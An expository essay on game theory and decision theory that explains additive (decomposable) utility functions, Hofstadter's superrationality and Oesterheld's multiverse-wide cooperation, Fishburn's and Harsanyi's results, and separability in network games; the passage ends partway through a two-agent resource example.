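# Non-additive utility functions and cooperation: when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do

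## Games, utility and cooperation between agents who never meet

When several people pursue the same aim, the value of one person's action can depend on what the others do. A second lifeguard who swims out to the same drowning man may add nothing, and one person cannot carry a piano without someone at the other end. A ten-dollar donation, however, adds ten dollars to a charity's account whatever others have given. Whether contributions are independent in this way matters most when people cannot talk beforehand. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) addresses this issue in a proposal for cooperation between civilisations too far apart ever to exchange signals. The proposal draws on a little game theory and a long-running dispute about rational choice.

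### Players, actions and utility

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of actions open to each player, and a utility function for each player. The utility function assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions, with higher numbers for outcomes that the player likes better. With n players, player i's utility is written uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁ is the first player's action, a₂ the second player's, and so on. Some utility functions can be written as a sum with one term for each agent's action, but the definition doesn't require this.

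Utility can reflect concerns other than money or selfish advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the consequence of a game can be a cash prize or a feeling of guilt, and game theorists work only with the players' evaluations of it. Someone who cares only about rainforests on another continent has a utility function in the same sense as a miser.

Players seldom know what an action will lead to, so they weigh the possible outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 2 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

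A utility function is fixed only up to its scale and its starting point, much as the same temperature has one number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Suppose someone assigns 0 to an evening at home, 6 to a walk and 10 to a concert, and must choose between a certain walk and a coin toss that leads either to the concert or to staying in. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5, so they choose the walk. Multiplying every number by ten and adding three gives 3 for home, 63 for the walk and 103 for the concert. The coin toss now has an expected utility of 53, so they still choose the walk. Both sets of numbers lead to the same choices between all other gambles too, so no behaviour could show which set is the "real" one. The relative sizes of the gaps don't change either, and on both scales the gap between home and the walk is one and a half times the gap between the walk and the concert.

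Oesterheld notes that if u describes an agent's preferences, then 100 · u and 0.01 · u describe them equally well. The choice of scale doesn't matter for a single agent, but it does when adding up the utilities of different agents, because the agent's preferences will dominate the sum if we use 100 · u and have almost no effect on it if we use 0.01 · u. Anyone who adds utilities across agents therefore has to choose a scale for each of them first, and philosophers and economists disagree about how, or whether, that can be done.

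### One prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game in the subject is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives, two strangers each receive a letter and must reply with the word "cooperate" or the word "defect", without any contact between them. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, sets these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
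|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| You defect | You get $5 | You get $1 |

Suppose both players care only about their own dollars. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 and cooperating pays $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

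The players end up at mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches alone to cooperation gets nothing instead of $1. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player can get $5 instead of $3 by defecting alone.

A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, such as cooperating only if a die shows a six. If you cooperate with probability p and the other player independently cooperates with probability q, your expected payoff is 1 + 4q − p(1 + q) dollars. This falls as p rises, whatever q is, so always defecting is still your best strategy in this game.

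Randomising can, however, increase what the pair earns together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a class of these games in which both players do better by randomising than by cooperating for certain. Raising the lone defector's prize from $5 to $10 puts the game in that class. Two players who each cooperate with probability two-thirds can then expect about $3.67 each, compared with $3 each if both cooperate for certain. The pair's total is now highest when one cooperates and the other defects, but two people in identical positions who cannot talk have few ways to act differently other than randomising independently.

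### The donation game and superrationality

Oesterheld's main example, adapted from Hofstadter, is a similar game with more players. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C adds $2 to the bank balance of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each participant cares only about her own balance, and they all learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

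D is dominant again because it pays $5 more than C however many of the others choose C. If all twenty follow that reasoning, each gets $5, whereas each would get 19 × $2 = $38 if all twenty chose C. A lone defector would get the most, $43, and a lone cooperator would get nothing.

Hofstadter actually sent such a letter in 1983, asking twenty friends to play. Each friend's answer counted as a move in the two-person game above against each of the other nineteen, so the game would have paid each of them $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He made clear that all the players were very bright, but the replies still surprised him. Of the first seven he recounts, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Another friend, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's.

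Hofstadter thought his friends had missed a step. If reasoning can determine the right choice, everyone who reasons well must reach the same one, just as two students in different places will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Twenty ideal reasoners in the same position will therefore send the same letter, so the only possible results are all C or all D, and all C is better for each of them. Hofstadter called this superrationality, which means choosing on the understanding that agents who reason like you will probably choose as you do.

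In this pure form, the argument applies only to perfect reasoners. Oesterheld prefers to start from similarity, which comes in degrees. An exact copy of you would certainly choose as you do, a copy missing one childhood memory almost certainly would, and the link weakens as the differences grow. A fairly weak link is enough in the donation game. Cooperating costs you $5 and each of the 19 other players who cooperates earns you $2, so cooperating is better if your choosing to do so raises the chance that each of them cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points (5 ÷ 38). Even so, Oesterheld doubts that correlations between ordinary people are often as strong as these thought experiments assume.

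A player called Dennis can't reasonably adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because whatever leads him to make an exception of himself would lead a player called Dana to make an exception of herself, and both would defect. Knowledge of what the others will do is a more serious problem. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predicting the replies, who tells you on your way to post a C that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so the case for cooperating collapses, at least for anyone who takes the new information at face value. People on Earth usually have some such evidence about one another, so Oesterheld expects superrationality to make little difference to everyday dealings.

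Whether the argument works depends on how expected utility should be calculated. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the action, so your own choice counts as evidence about people who think like you. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. In the two-person game, suppose the opponent matches your choice 90% of the time, whichever you make. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 and defecting is worth 0.1 × $5 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.40. A causal decision theorist replies that your choice doesn't affect the opponent's letter, so both calculations should use the same probability that the opponent cooperates, which makes defecting worth more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with one's psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious".

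The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is unresolved. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much stronger, but concedes that most philosophers seem to lean towards it. He cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which the two theories disagree in the same way. About 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer. Several newer theories also support superrationality, so it doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, but it does require causal decision theory, at least in its standard form, to be wrong.

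### Civilisations out of reach

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the donation game played across the universe. It starts from the physical premise that the universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and that most of it is beyond any possible contact with us. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives the rest of the argument. Among so many civilisations, some are likely to have members similar enough to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. Many of them will have different goals, and may care about what happens outside their own region. Each could gain if all gave some weight to one another's goals, but they can't communicate or enforce a bargain, so they face a collective prisoner's dilemma. The proposal is that they should serve one another's values anyway, because their decisions are correlated.

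Oesterheld illustrates the gain from cooperation with someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world where little of it is left. She can achieve 1 more unit of what she values by reducing it further, or spend the same effort on art, science and happy lives and achieve 100 units for agents elsewhere who value those. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also full of creatures in pain, whom she could help with little effort. If both follow the rule of helping where it takes little effort, both get far more of what they value than if each had pursued only her own values.

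The agents could hold many kinds of values. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, while average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of individuals. Oesterheld proposes that cooperators with such different values all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their individual utility functions. Because they never communicate, each has to arrive at the same weighted sum independently.

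Nobody is in the postal worker's position with respect to agents in unreachable places, because nobody has reports of what those agents have decided. Large numbers of agents make up for weak correlation. Suppose that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, and that our cooperating raises the probability that each of the rest cooperates by only one percentage point. If the rest number a billion, we can still expect ten million more cooperators. A strict causal decision theorist would not count this as a reason to cooperate, because our cooperating is only evidence that the others cooperate and does not cause them to. ECL has not become a large field. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, a reading list from one of the groups that worked on the idea, says that ECL used to be called "multiverse-wide superrationality" and is not among the group's current research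 priorities.

Oesterheld uses an idealised case to work out how much an agent should give up for strangers. There are n agents whose decisions match perfectly and whose goals neither help nor hinder one another. Each can produce either an amount b of what she herself values, or an amount c for each of k other agents chosen at random. If everyone looks after herself, each ends up with b. If everyone helps, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any given helper, and there are n helpers, so she can expect n × (k/n) × c = kc. She should therefore help whenever kc is greater than b. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it gives no special weight to her own values.

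Oesterheld says that the assumption of perfect symmetry is unrealistic. Adding up the help from all n agents also assumes that each contribution is worth the same however much help has already arrived. This is true of dollars in a bank account, but a civilisation might value things for which it is false. An agent trying to serve those values could not work out what her own help was worth without some idea of what everyone else was doing.

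## What it means for a utility function to split into local parts

An agent who wants to serve someone else's values can ignore what everyone else is doing only if those values have a particular mathematical form, which Oesterheld defines as follows. There are n agents, and agent j chooses an action aⱼ. Agent i's utility function is additive, or decomposable, if there are functions uᵢ₁, uᵢ₂, …, uᵢₙ such that, for every combination of actions,

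uᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

Each function uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) on the right is a local utility function. It is the value to agent i of agent j's action aⱼ, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's action. If agent j wants to benefit agent i, she only has to pick the action that makes uᵢⱼ as large as possible.

The donation game with twenty players has an additive utility function. A player's balance is $5 if she answers D, plus $2 for each other player who answers C, so there is one term per player. An arbitrary utility function over twenty people's answers needs a separate number for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. An additive one needs only 21 numbers, a starting value and the difference that each player's answer makes. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, study additive forms largely because the number of cases otherwise grows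 exponentially with the number of things that matter.

The local functions are not unique, because you can add 7 to one and subtract 7 from another without changing the total. An agent's action therefore has no well-defined absolute value, but the difference in value between two of her actions is fixed, and she needs only that difference to choose between them.

Oesterheld singles out this class because joint plans are fragile. Suppose a plan is best if everyone follows it, but one agent's part does harm unless another agent does hers. Agents who can't talk may easily settle on different plans, and the result could be catastrophic. Oesterheld calls a game a coordination problem if at least one player's utility function is not additive. This is broader than the term's usual meaning in game theory.

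### A test with four outcomes

With two agents who can each either act or not act, there is a simple way to check for additivity. Suppose u is additive, so that u = f(first agent's action) + g(second agent's action). Then

u(both act) + u(neither acts) = f(act) + g(act) + f(not) + g(not),

u(only the first acts) + u(only the second acts) = f(act) + g(not) + f(not) + g(act).

The right-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the left-hand sides must be equal. The difference between them is the interaction term:

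I = u(both act) + u(neither acts) − u(only the first acts) − u(only the second acts).

The utility function u is additive if and only if I is zero. When I is zero, the utility in all four cases equals u(neither acts), plus u(only the first acts) − u(neither acts) if the first agent acts, plus u(only the second acts) − u(neither acts) if the second agent acts. Each added term depends on only one agent's action, so u is additive.

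Writing the terms in another order shows what I measures:

I = [u(both act) − u(only the second acts)] − [u(only the first acts) − u(neither acts)].

The first bracket is what the first agent's action adds when the second agent also acts, and the second bracket is what it adds when the second agent doesn't. So I is how much the value of one agent's action changes when the other agent also acts.

If a rescue is worth 1 and either of the two lifeguards can save the man alone, then I = 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. Their contributions are substitutes, because each makes the other worth less. For two people and a piano that neither can lift alone, I = 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = +1. Their contributions are complements, because each makes the other worth more. For two ten-dollar donations, measured in dollars, I = 20 + 0 − 10 − 10 = 0.

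Changing the scale of u does not change whether I is positive, negative or zero. Multiplying u by ten multiplies I by ten, and adding a constant to u leaves I unchanged because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. Changing which choice counts as acting can change the sign of I, but not whether I is zero. For example, if we counted staying ashore as the action for one lifeguard and swimming out as the action for the other, I would be +1.

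With more agents or more actions, I has to be zero for every pair of agents and every pair of actions open to each of them, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If it is, the difference one agent makes by switching actions doesn't depend on what the others do. You can then start from any combination of actions, switch the agents one at a time, and add up the differences.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas

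The test distinguishes two games that look almost the same. A lone defector gets $5 in Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma and $4 in the other game.

| Your answer, then the other player's | Your payoff in the $4 dilemma | Your payoff in the $5 dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | $3 | $3 |
| C, D | $0 | $0 |
| D, C | $4 | $5 |
| D, D | $1 | $1 |

In the $4 dilemma, 3 + 1 = 0 + 4, so the interaction term is zero. You get $3 if the other player cooperates, plus $1 if you defect. This is a two-person donation game, in which each player can give up $1 so that the other receives $3.

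In the $5 dilemma, counting cooperation as acting, I = 3 + 1 − 0 − 5 = −1, so no pair of local functions can produce these payoffs. The other player's cooperation is worth $3 to you if you cooperate, and your own defection is worth $1 if the other player defects, so an additive utility function would give a lone defector $4 rather than $5. Because only a lone defector gets the extra dollar, defecting gains you $1 against a defector but $2 against a cooperator. The extra dollar also changes how strongly the two choices must correlate before cooperating has the higher expected payoff.

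Having a dominant action doesn't make your utility function additive. If your utility function is additive, you always have an action that is best whatever the others do, namely the one that maximises your own local term. Treutlein calls Nash equilibria trivial in this case, since each player just optimises for their own values in their own universe. But defection is also dominant in the $5 dilemma, where utility is not additive because the other player's choice changes how much better defection is for you.

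### Gambles and correlation

Agents who can't observe one another have to choose between gambles, so it matters what additivity implies when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin decides both players' answers. In the matched gamble, both cooperate on heads and both defect on tails. In the mismatched gamble, on heads you cooperate and the other player defects, and on tails you swap roles. Each player has a 50% chance of cooperating in either gamble, so the gambles differ only in whether the two answers agree.

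In the $4 dilemma, the matched gamble is worth (3 + 1)/2 = $2 and the mismatched one (0 + 4)/2 = $2, so a player who cares only about expected dollars is indifferent between them. In the $5 dilemma, the matched gamble is still worth $2, but the mismatched one is worth $2.50, so the same player prefers that the answers differ.

The general formula is short. Let p be the chance that the first agent acts, q the chance that the second acts, and r the chance that both do. Expected utility is then

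u(neither acts) + p × [u(only the first acts) − u(neither acts)] + q × [u(only the second acts) − u(neither acts)] + r × I.

Correlation enters only through r. If I is zero, the last term vanishes and the agent needs to know only p and q. She wants r to be small if contributions are substitutes and large if they are complements.

Bacchus and Grove give an example with complements. An agent assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy but not wealthy, 1 to being wealthy but not healthy, and 0 to being neither, so I = 5 + 0 − 2 − 1 = +2. If health and wealth each have an independent 50% chance, her expected utility is 2. If she instead has a 50% chance of having both and a 50% chance of having neither, it is 2.5. She is better off in the second case even though her chance of health and her chance of wealth are the same in both.

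The idea of defining additivity by such comparisons goes back to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), he noted that people often rate job candidates, products and other things with procedures that implicitly assume additivity, and that nobody had given a satisfactory definition of it in terms of gambles. He proposed one based on indifference between special pairs of gambles, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy it has an additive utility function.

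In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) gives the condition for outcomes with several factors, where every combination of factor values is possible, as in a game where each player chooses freely. Expected utility is additive across the factors if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two 50–50 gambles in which each factor, taken separately, has the same probabilities. Checking 50–50 gambles is enough because this indifference forces every interaction term to be zero.

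Fishburn also gives an example where he expects the condition to fail. One gamble gives you an even chance of earning either $5,000 in each of two years or $100,000 in each. Another gives you an even chance of earning $5,000 and then $100,000, or $100,000 and then $5,000. Both gambles offer the same chances in each single year, but he suspects many people would prefer the second, which guarantees one good year. He thinks the condition might be more reasonable when the factors are different in kind.

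An additive agent can still have reason to care about correlation between her own choice and other people's. If she reasons evidentially, her own cooperation raises each other person's chance of cooperating, and those chances go into the formula. Once the chances are given, she can ignore how the others' choices are correlated with one another. Suppose each of the other nineteen players in the donation game has a 50% chance of answering C. She can expect 19 × 0.5 × $2 = $19 from them whether they toss nineteen separate coins or all follow a single coin, although with a single coin she will get either $38 or nothing.

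### Additive rankings are not enough

In both the $4 dilemma and the $5 dilemma, a player likes being the lone defector best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then being the lone cooperator. Someone who knew only this ranking could represent it with the numbers 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are additive, or with 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are not. Additivity of expected utility is therefore a stronger property than additivity of a ranking.

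The difference is easiest to see with products. Adding 1 to each of the health and wealth utilities above changes none of the agent's choices and gives 6, 3, 2 and 1. Each of these is the product of a health factor (3 with health, 1 without) and a wealth factor (2 with wealth, 1 without). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, since log 6 = log 3 + log 2. Larger numbers have larger logarithms, so the four outcomes keep the same ranking, which is therefore additive.

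But an agent whose utilities are the logarithms ranks the outcomes in the same order and makes different choices only when there is risk. For example, each agent might have to choose between being healthy but not wealthy for certain, and an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither. For the original agent, the certain outcome is worth 3 and the gamble is worth (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, so she gambles. With natural logarithms, the certain outcome is worth about 1.10 and the gamble about 0.90, so the second agent takes the certain outcome.

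Suppose that, for every group of factors, an agent's preferences over gambles on that group don't depend on the levels of the other factors. Bacchus and Grove report the standard result that her utility function can then be written either as a sum with one term per factor or as a constant plus a product with one term per factor. Their health and wealth example meets this condition and takes the product form.

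Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, weakened the condition and derived three possible forms, additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive. They also found that if utility has no upper or lower limit, the function must be additive unless preferences over some factor reverse. For example, if utility is x × y, more x is better when y is positive and worse when y is negative.

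The classic result for rankings alone is due to the economist Gérard Debreu, and Fishburn's book gives a version of it. Suppose that at least three goods matter to you, that each can vary without gaps, and that your preferences are continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in a bundle never make its ranking jump. Suppose also that when two bundles contain the same amount of some good, your preference between them doesn't depend on that amount. For example, if you prefer two loaves and one apple to one loaf and four apples when you have one jar of honey, you still do when you have ten. Then each amount of each good can be given a number so that you always prefer the bundle with the higher total. These numbers are fixed apart from their scale and starting points.

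With only two goods this condition is too weak, because it requires only that your ranking of amounts of bread doesn't depend on how many apples you have, and vice versa. A further condition, called the hexagon condition, rules out the remaining cases. Suppose you are indifferent between two loaves with one apple and one loaf with two apples, and also between three loaves with one apple, two of each, and one loaf with three apples. Then you must be indifferent between three loaves with two apples and two loaves with three apples. In other words, if you have two of each, adding a third loaf must be as good as adding a third apple.

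Even when all of Debreu's conditions hold, an agent's utilities for gambles may not be additive. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* derives the most general form such utilities can take when they also increase with each factor in a specified way, and a sum is only a special case of that form. Civilisations that can't contact one another never choose between sure outcomes, because each is uncertain about what the others will do. Oesterheld therefore uses utilities whose expected values represent an agent's choices between gambles, so an additive ranking of sure outcomes would not be enough to let his cooperators ignore one another.

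### Separability across opponents

Economists also use a weaker kind of additivity, which is easy to confuse with Oesterheld's. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, study games in which each player deals with a set of neighbours, such as students whose effort depends on how hard their friends work. In these models a player's utility often has the form

uᵢ(s) = sum over all opponents j of gᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ),

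where sᵢ is the player's own action and sⱼ is the opponent's. Each term depends on two actions instead of one. What one opponent does for you may depend on what you do, but not on what your other opponents do.

Root and Sadler identify opponent independence as one requirement this form places on a player's preferences. Suppose you are going to a party that Ann and Bob might also attend. If you would rather Bob came when Ann is there, you can't prefer him to stay away when she isn't. More generally, with your own action held fixed, your ranking of what the other opponents might do can't depend on what any one opponent does.

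Another requirement, strategic independence, concerns your own choices. If Ann's decision to come can change your choice from staying at home to going, it can never change your choice from going to staying at home, whoever else is there. This requirement fails if you enjoy Ann's company on her own but can't bear to be in a room with her and Bob together.

Even together, these two requirements don't guarantee the separable form. Root and Sadler combine them into a stronger condition, joint independence, which also covers comparisons where you and your opponents change actions at the same time. They prove that joint independence is equivalent to separability across opponents, given continuous preferences, action sets without gaps and enough variety in what the opponents can do. When players have only a few actions each, there may be no fixed number of comparisons that is enough to establish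 separability from rankings alone. With utilities for gambles, by contrast, you can always tell whether Oesterheld's form holds by checking four outcomes at a time.

Every two-player game is separable in Root and Sadler's sense, because with only one opponent the sum has a single term, and that term can be the whole utility function. Both prisoner's dilemmas are therefore separable, although only the $4 dilemma is additive in Oesterheld's sense.

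Hofstadter's actual experiment shows the same gap with more players. Each friend's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from nineteen $5 dilemmas, one per opponent. If k of the others cooperate, cooperating earns 3k dollars and defecting earns 5k + (19 − k) = 4k + 19. The gain from defecting is therefore 19 + k dollars, which rises with each additional cooperator. Oesterheld changed the payoffs so that the gain is always $5, which turned a game that is separable only across opponents into one that is fully additive.

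The most common utility function in this literature shows exactly where the two properties come apart. In the model that Root and Sadler take as their starting point, actions are numbers, such as hours of effort, and

uᵢ = bᵢsᵢ + sᵢ × (sum over j of gᵢⱼsⱼ) − sᵢ²/2,

where bᵢ and the gᵢⱼ are constants. If you compare effort 0 with effort 1 for player i and for opponent j, the interaction term is exactly gᵢⱼ. A positive gᵢⱼ makes their efforts complements and a negative one makes them substitutes. The function is separable across opponents whatever these constants are, but it is additive in Oesterheld's sense only if all of them are zero.

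Root and Sadler also give a version of their result for gambles. A player's expected utility has their form if and only if she is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same joint probabilities for her action and any one opponent's action. So she may care whether her choices match Ann's and whether they match Bob's, but once those probabilities are fixed, she doesn't care whether Ann's choices match Bob's. An agent who is additive in Oesterheld's sense doesn't care about any of these matches. Fishburn had already proved a similar theorem for any collection of overlapping groups of factors.

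The weaker property is still useful to someone who wants to help. If player i's values are separable across opponents, a helper has to predict what player i will do, but not what the other helpers will do. Sending seed to a farmer with such values is worth more if she ploughs her field, but its value doesn't depend on who else sends seed. Rescues lack even this property. If you stay ashore while two colleagues decide whether to swim out, the value of each colleague's effort depends on what the other does.

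A still weaker property is enough for economists who want to predict behaviour, but it would mislead someone trying to help. The separable function need only rank a player's own actions correctly, given what the others do. Root and Sadler show that, under stronger technical conditions, strategic independence by itself guarantees such a function. But the function may be wrong about what the player wants from other people. In one of their examples, a player benefits when her neighbours do more, but the value of the separable function that correctly predicts her choices falls. Someone who used this function to decide how to help her would make her worse off.

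### What counts as a part

Whether a utility function is additive depends on how we divide the world into parts. Bacchus and Grove always define additivity relative to a particular partition of the factors. Suppose you care about how many pianos get moved, and there are two movers in Lisbon and two in Oslo, with one piano in each city. Your utility function is additive across the two cities, because what happens in Oslo makes no difference to the value of moving the piano in Lisbon, but it isn't additive across the four movers, because neither mover in a city can move the piano alone.

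Merging parts never destroys additivity, because the merged terms were already being added. If everything is merged into one part, every utility function is trivially additive. Dividing parts further, or along different lines, can destroy additivity. For example, someone who prefers Fishburn's guaranteed good year has a utility function that is not additive across years, but it may still be additive across the people whose actions affect her.

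In Oesterheld's model, each agent's action is a whole strategy for her own part of the universe, so a local utility function can be arbitrarily complicated within that part. An agent who values great orchestras cares how the players in each orchestra fit together, and a violinist's contribution may be worthless without the cellos. Her utility function can still be additive across civilisations, as long as the value she places on one civilisation's music doesn't depend on what the others play. The musicians who depend on one another are then all in the same civilisation, where they can coordinate directly.

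## The case for assuming that values are additive

Oesterheld finds additivity a more natural assumption for civilisations that can't reach one another than in ordinary game theory, where he accepts that it would be "a severe limitation". Nothing one of these civilisations does can physically help or hinder another. Additivity would be a bad assumption for people who share a planet. For example, two farmers who pump water from the same river affect each other's crops, so the value of one farmer's pumping to someone who wants as much grain as possible depends on how much the other pumps.

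Write oⱼ(aⱼ) for what happens in agent j's region when she chooses aⱼ. If the regions are causally separate, agent i's utility function has the form

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Vᵢ(o₁(a₁), …, oₙ(aₙ)),

where Vᵢ is the value that agent i places on the whole collection of regional outcomes. The farmers don't fit this form, since each harvest depends on both farmers' actions. But Vᵢ could still be any function at all. Separation guarantees that uᵢ is additive only if Vᵢ is itself a sum with one term for each region, so the case for additivity also depends on what people value.

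### Values that add up across regions

Total utilitarianism is additive, because the total well-being in the universe is the sum of the well-being in each region. The goal of minimising total suffering is also additive.

An ethical argument also supports treating distant regions as separate terms. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, start from a well-known objection to average utilitarianism. If a new life is good only when it raises the average, then whether you should have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. They think people in galaxies too far away to exchange messages with us are just as irrelevant to that decision.

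A stronger assumption is that lives unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Together with a few other assumptions, it leads to a family of additive theories. These other assumptions are that it doesn't matter who has which life, that any two outcomes can be compared, that making someone better off at nobody's expense is an improvement, and that tiny changes in welfare don't change the ranking abruptly. The family includes total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism (a life counts by how far its well-being exceeds some fixed level) and prioritarianism (a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is).

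Tarsney and colleagues don't think everyone troubled by the Egyptian example has to go this far. Someone might object to inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. For her, the value of a new life depends on other lives. But neither relationship can hold between civilisations that never make contact, so her utility function could still be additive across regions.

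This argument supports only an additive ranking of outcomes. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by total well-being but is risk-averse about the total, so that her utility is its square root. If two regions can each contribute 0 or 1 unit of well-being and nothing else exists, her interaction term is √2 + 0 − 1 − 1, or about −0.59. A total utilitarian's utility function is additive only if she is neutral about risks to the total.

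Nobody knows how common additive values are. Oesterheld suspects that additivity "mostly" holds for the values of people who care about what happens across the multiverse, but he has no survey to support this. Philosophers disagree about whether a world's value is just the sum of the values of the individuals in it, which Tarsney and Thomas call "a central dividing line" in the theory of value. Treutlein assumes additivity in many of his results because it makes the analysis much easier. He admits that this excludes some notable value systems, such as those with diminishing returns to some good across the whole multiverse and those concerned with the average happiness of all beings.

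### One compromise from many values

Additivity is most useful to agents trying to serve many value systems at once. Oesterheld's cooperators all maximise a compromise utility function, U. He initially requires only that, for any two gambles P and Q over what everyone does, if every agent's expected utility is at least as high under P as under Q, then so is the expected value of U.

This is enough to determine the form of U. By a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, and a constant b such that, on a suitable scale,

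U = b + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

This seemingly mild requirement rules out some attractive compromises, such as judging each outcome by its worst-off agent. Suppose plan X gives two agents utilities of 10 and 0, plan Y gives them 0 and 10, and plan Z gives them 4 each. By the worst-off standard, X and Y are worth 0 and Z is worth 4, so a coin toss between X and Y is worth 0 and ranks below Z. Yet each agent has an expected utility of 5 from the coin toss and so prefers it to Z.

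To see why only weighted sums remain, take two gambles that give every agent the same expected utility. Oesterheld's requirement then applies in both directions, so U must rate the gambles equally. The expected value of U therefore depends only on the agents' expected utilities. If you toss a coin to decide between two gambles, each agent's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities under the two gambles, and the expected value of U is likewise halfway between its two expected values. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. A function of several numbers with this property is a constant plus a weighted sum, and a further argument shows that we can choose weights that aren't negative. Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, as Oesterheld notes, but others have since published correct ones.

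A compromise U might meet the requirement only roughly, sometimes rating P below Q by up to a small amount ε even though everyone likes P at least as much as Q. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that some weighted sum then stays within ε/2 of U everywhere.

Oesterheld's next theorem is that if every uᵢ is additive, so is U. The proof substitutes the local utility functions into Harsanyi's formula and rearranges:

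U(a₁, …, aₙ) = b + sum over i of λᵢuᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ)

= b + sum over i of λᵢ × [sum over j of uᵢⱼ(aⱼ)]

= b + sum over j of [sum over i of λᵢuᵢⱼ(aⱼ)]

= sum over j of [b/n + sum over i of λᵢuᵢⱼ(aⱼ)].

The third line adds up the same terms in a different order, and the fourth divides b equally among the n agents. Each bracket in the fourth line depends on only one agent's action, so U is additive, and agent j's local utility function is

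Uⱼ(aⱼ) = b/n + λ₁u₁ⱼ(aⱼ) + λ₂u₂ⱼ(aⱼ) + … + λₙuₙⱼ(aⱼ).

(The last line of the proof in Oesterheld's paper omits the sum over i, which is evidently a slip.)

To maximise Uⱼ, agent j has to know the weights and what each of her options is worth to each value system. She doesn't have to know what the other agents are doing. If every agent maximises her own local function, together they maximise U, so they carry out the best joint plan without having agreed on one.

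Ties between options can still leave a player worse off than without a compromise. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and both get 0 if they don't cooperate. With equal weights, all of these choices are equally good. If the first player produces 2 for himself and −1 for the second, while the second produces 0.5 for each, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, so the second player does worse than the 0 he would have got without cooperating. Treutlein proves that with additive utilities the result is at least Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. He also thinks exact ties are very unlikely in practice.

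A single value system that isn't additive can keep the theorem from applying. The interaction term of U between two agents' actions is λ₁I₁ + λ₂I₂ + … + λₙIₙ, where Iᵢ is the interaction term of uᵢ. Additive values contribute nothing to this sum, so if just one value system with a positive weight has a non-zero interaction term, U also has a non-zero interaction term. This term is small if that system's weight is small, which may be why "mostly" additive values seem good enough for many purposes. Oesterheld still warns people with additive values that coordination concerns them too. They could exclude the non-additive value systems from the compromise, but he thinks they would then be more likely to be excluded in other ways themselves.

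### Alice and Bob

Treutlein illustrates the gains from cooperation with Alice, who has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, who has 5. They live in separate regions, and each can spend resources on either person's goal. Every unit spent on Alice's goal gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's goal becomes harder to advance in a region as work on it continues there, so s units spent on it in one region give him √(2s). If Alice spends A on her own goal and Bob spends B on hers, then

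Alice's utility = A + B,

Bob's utility = √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)).

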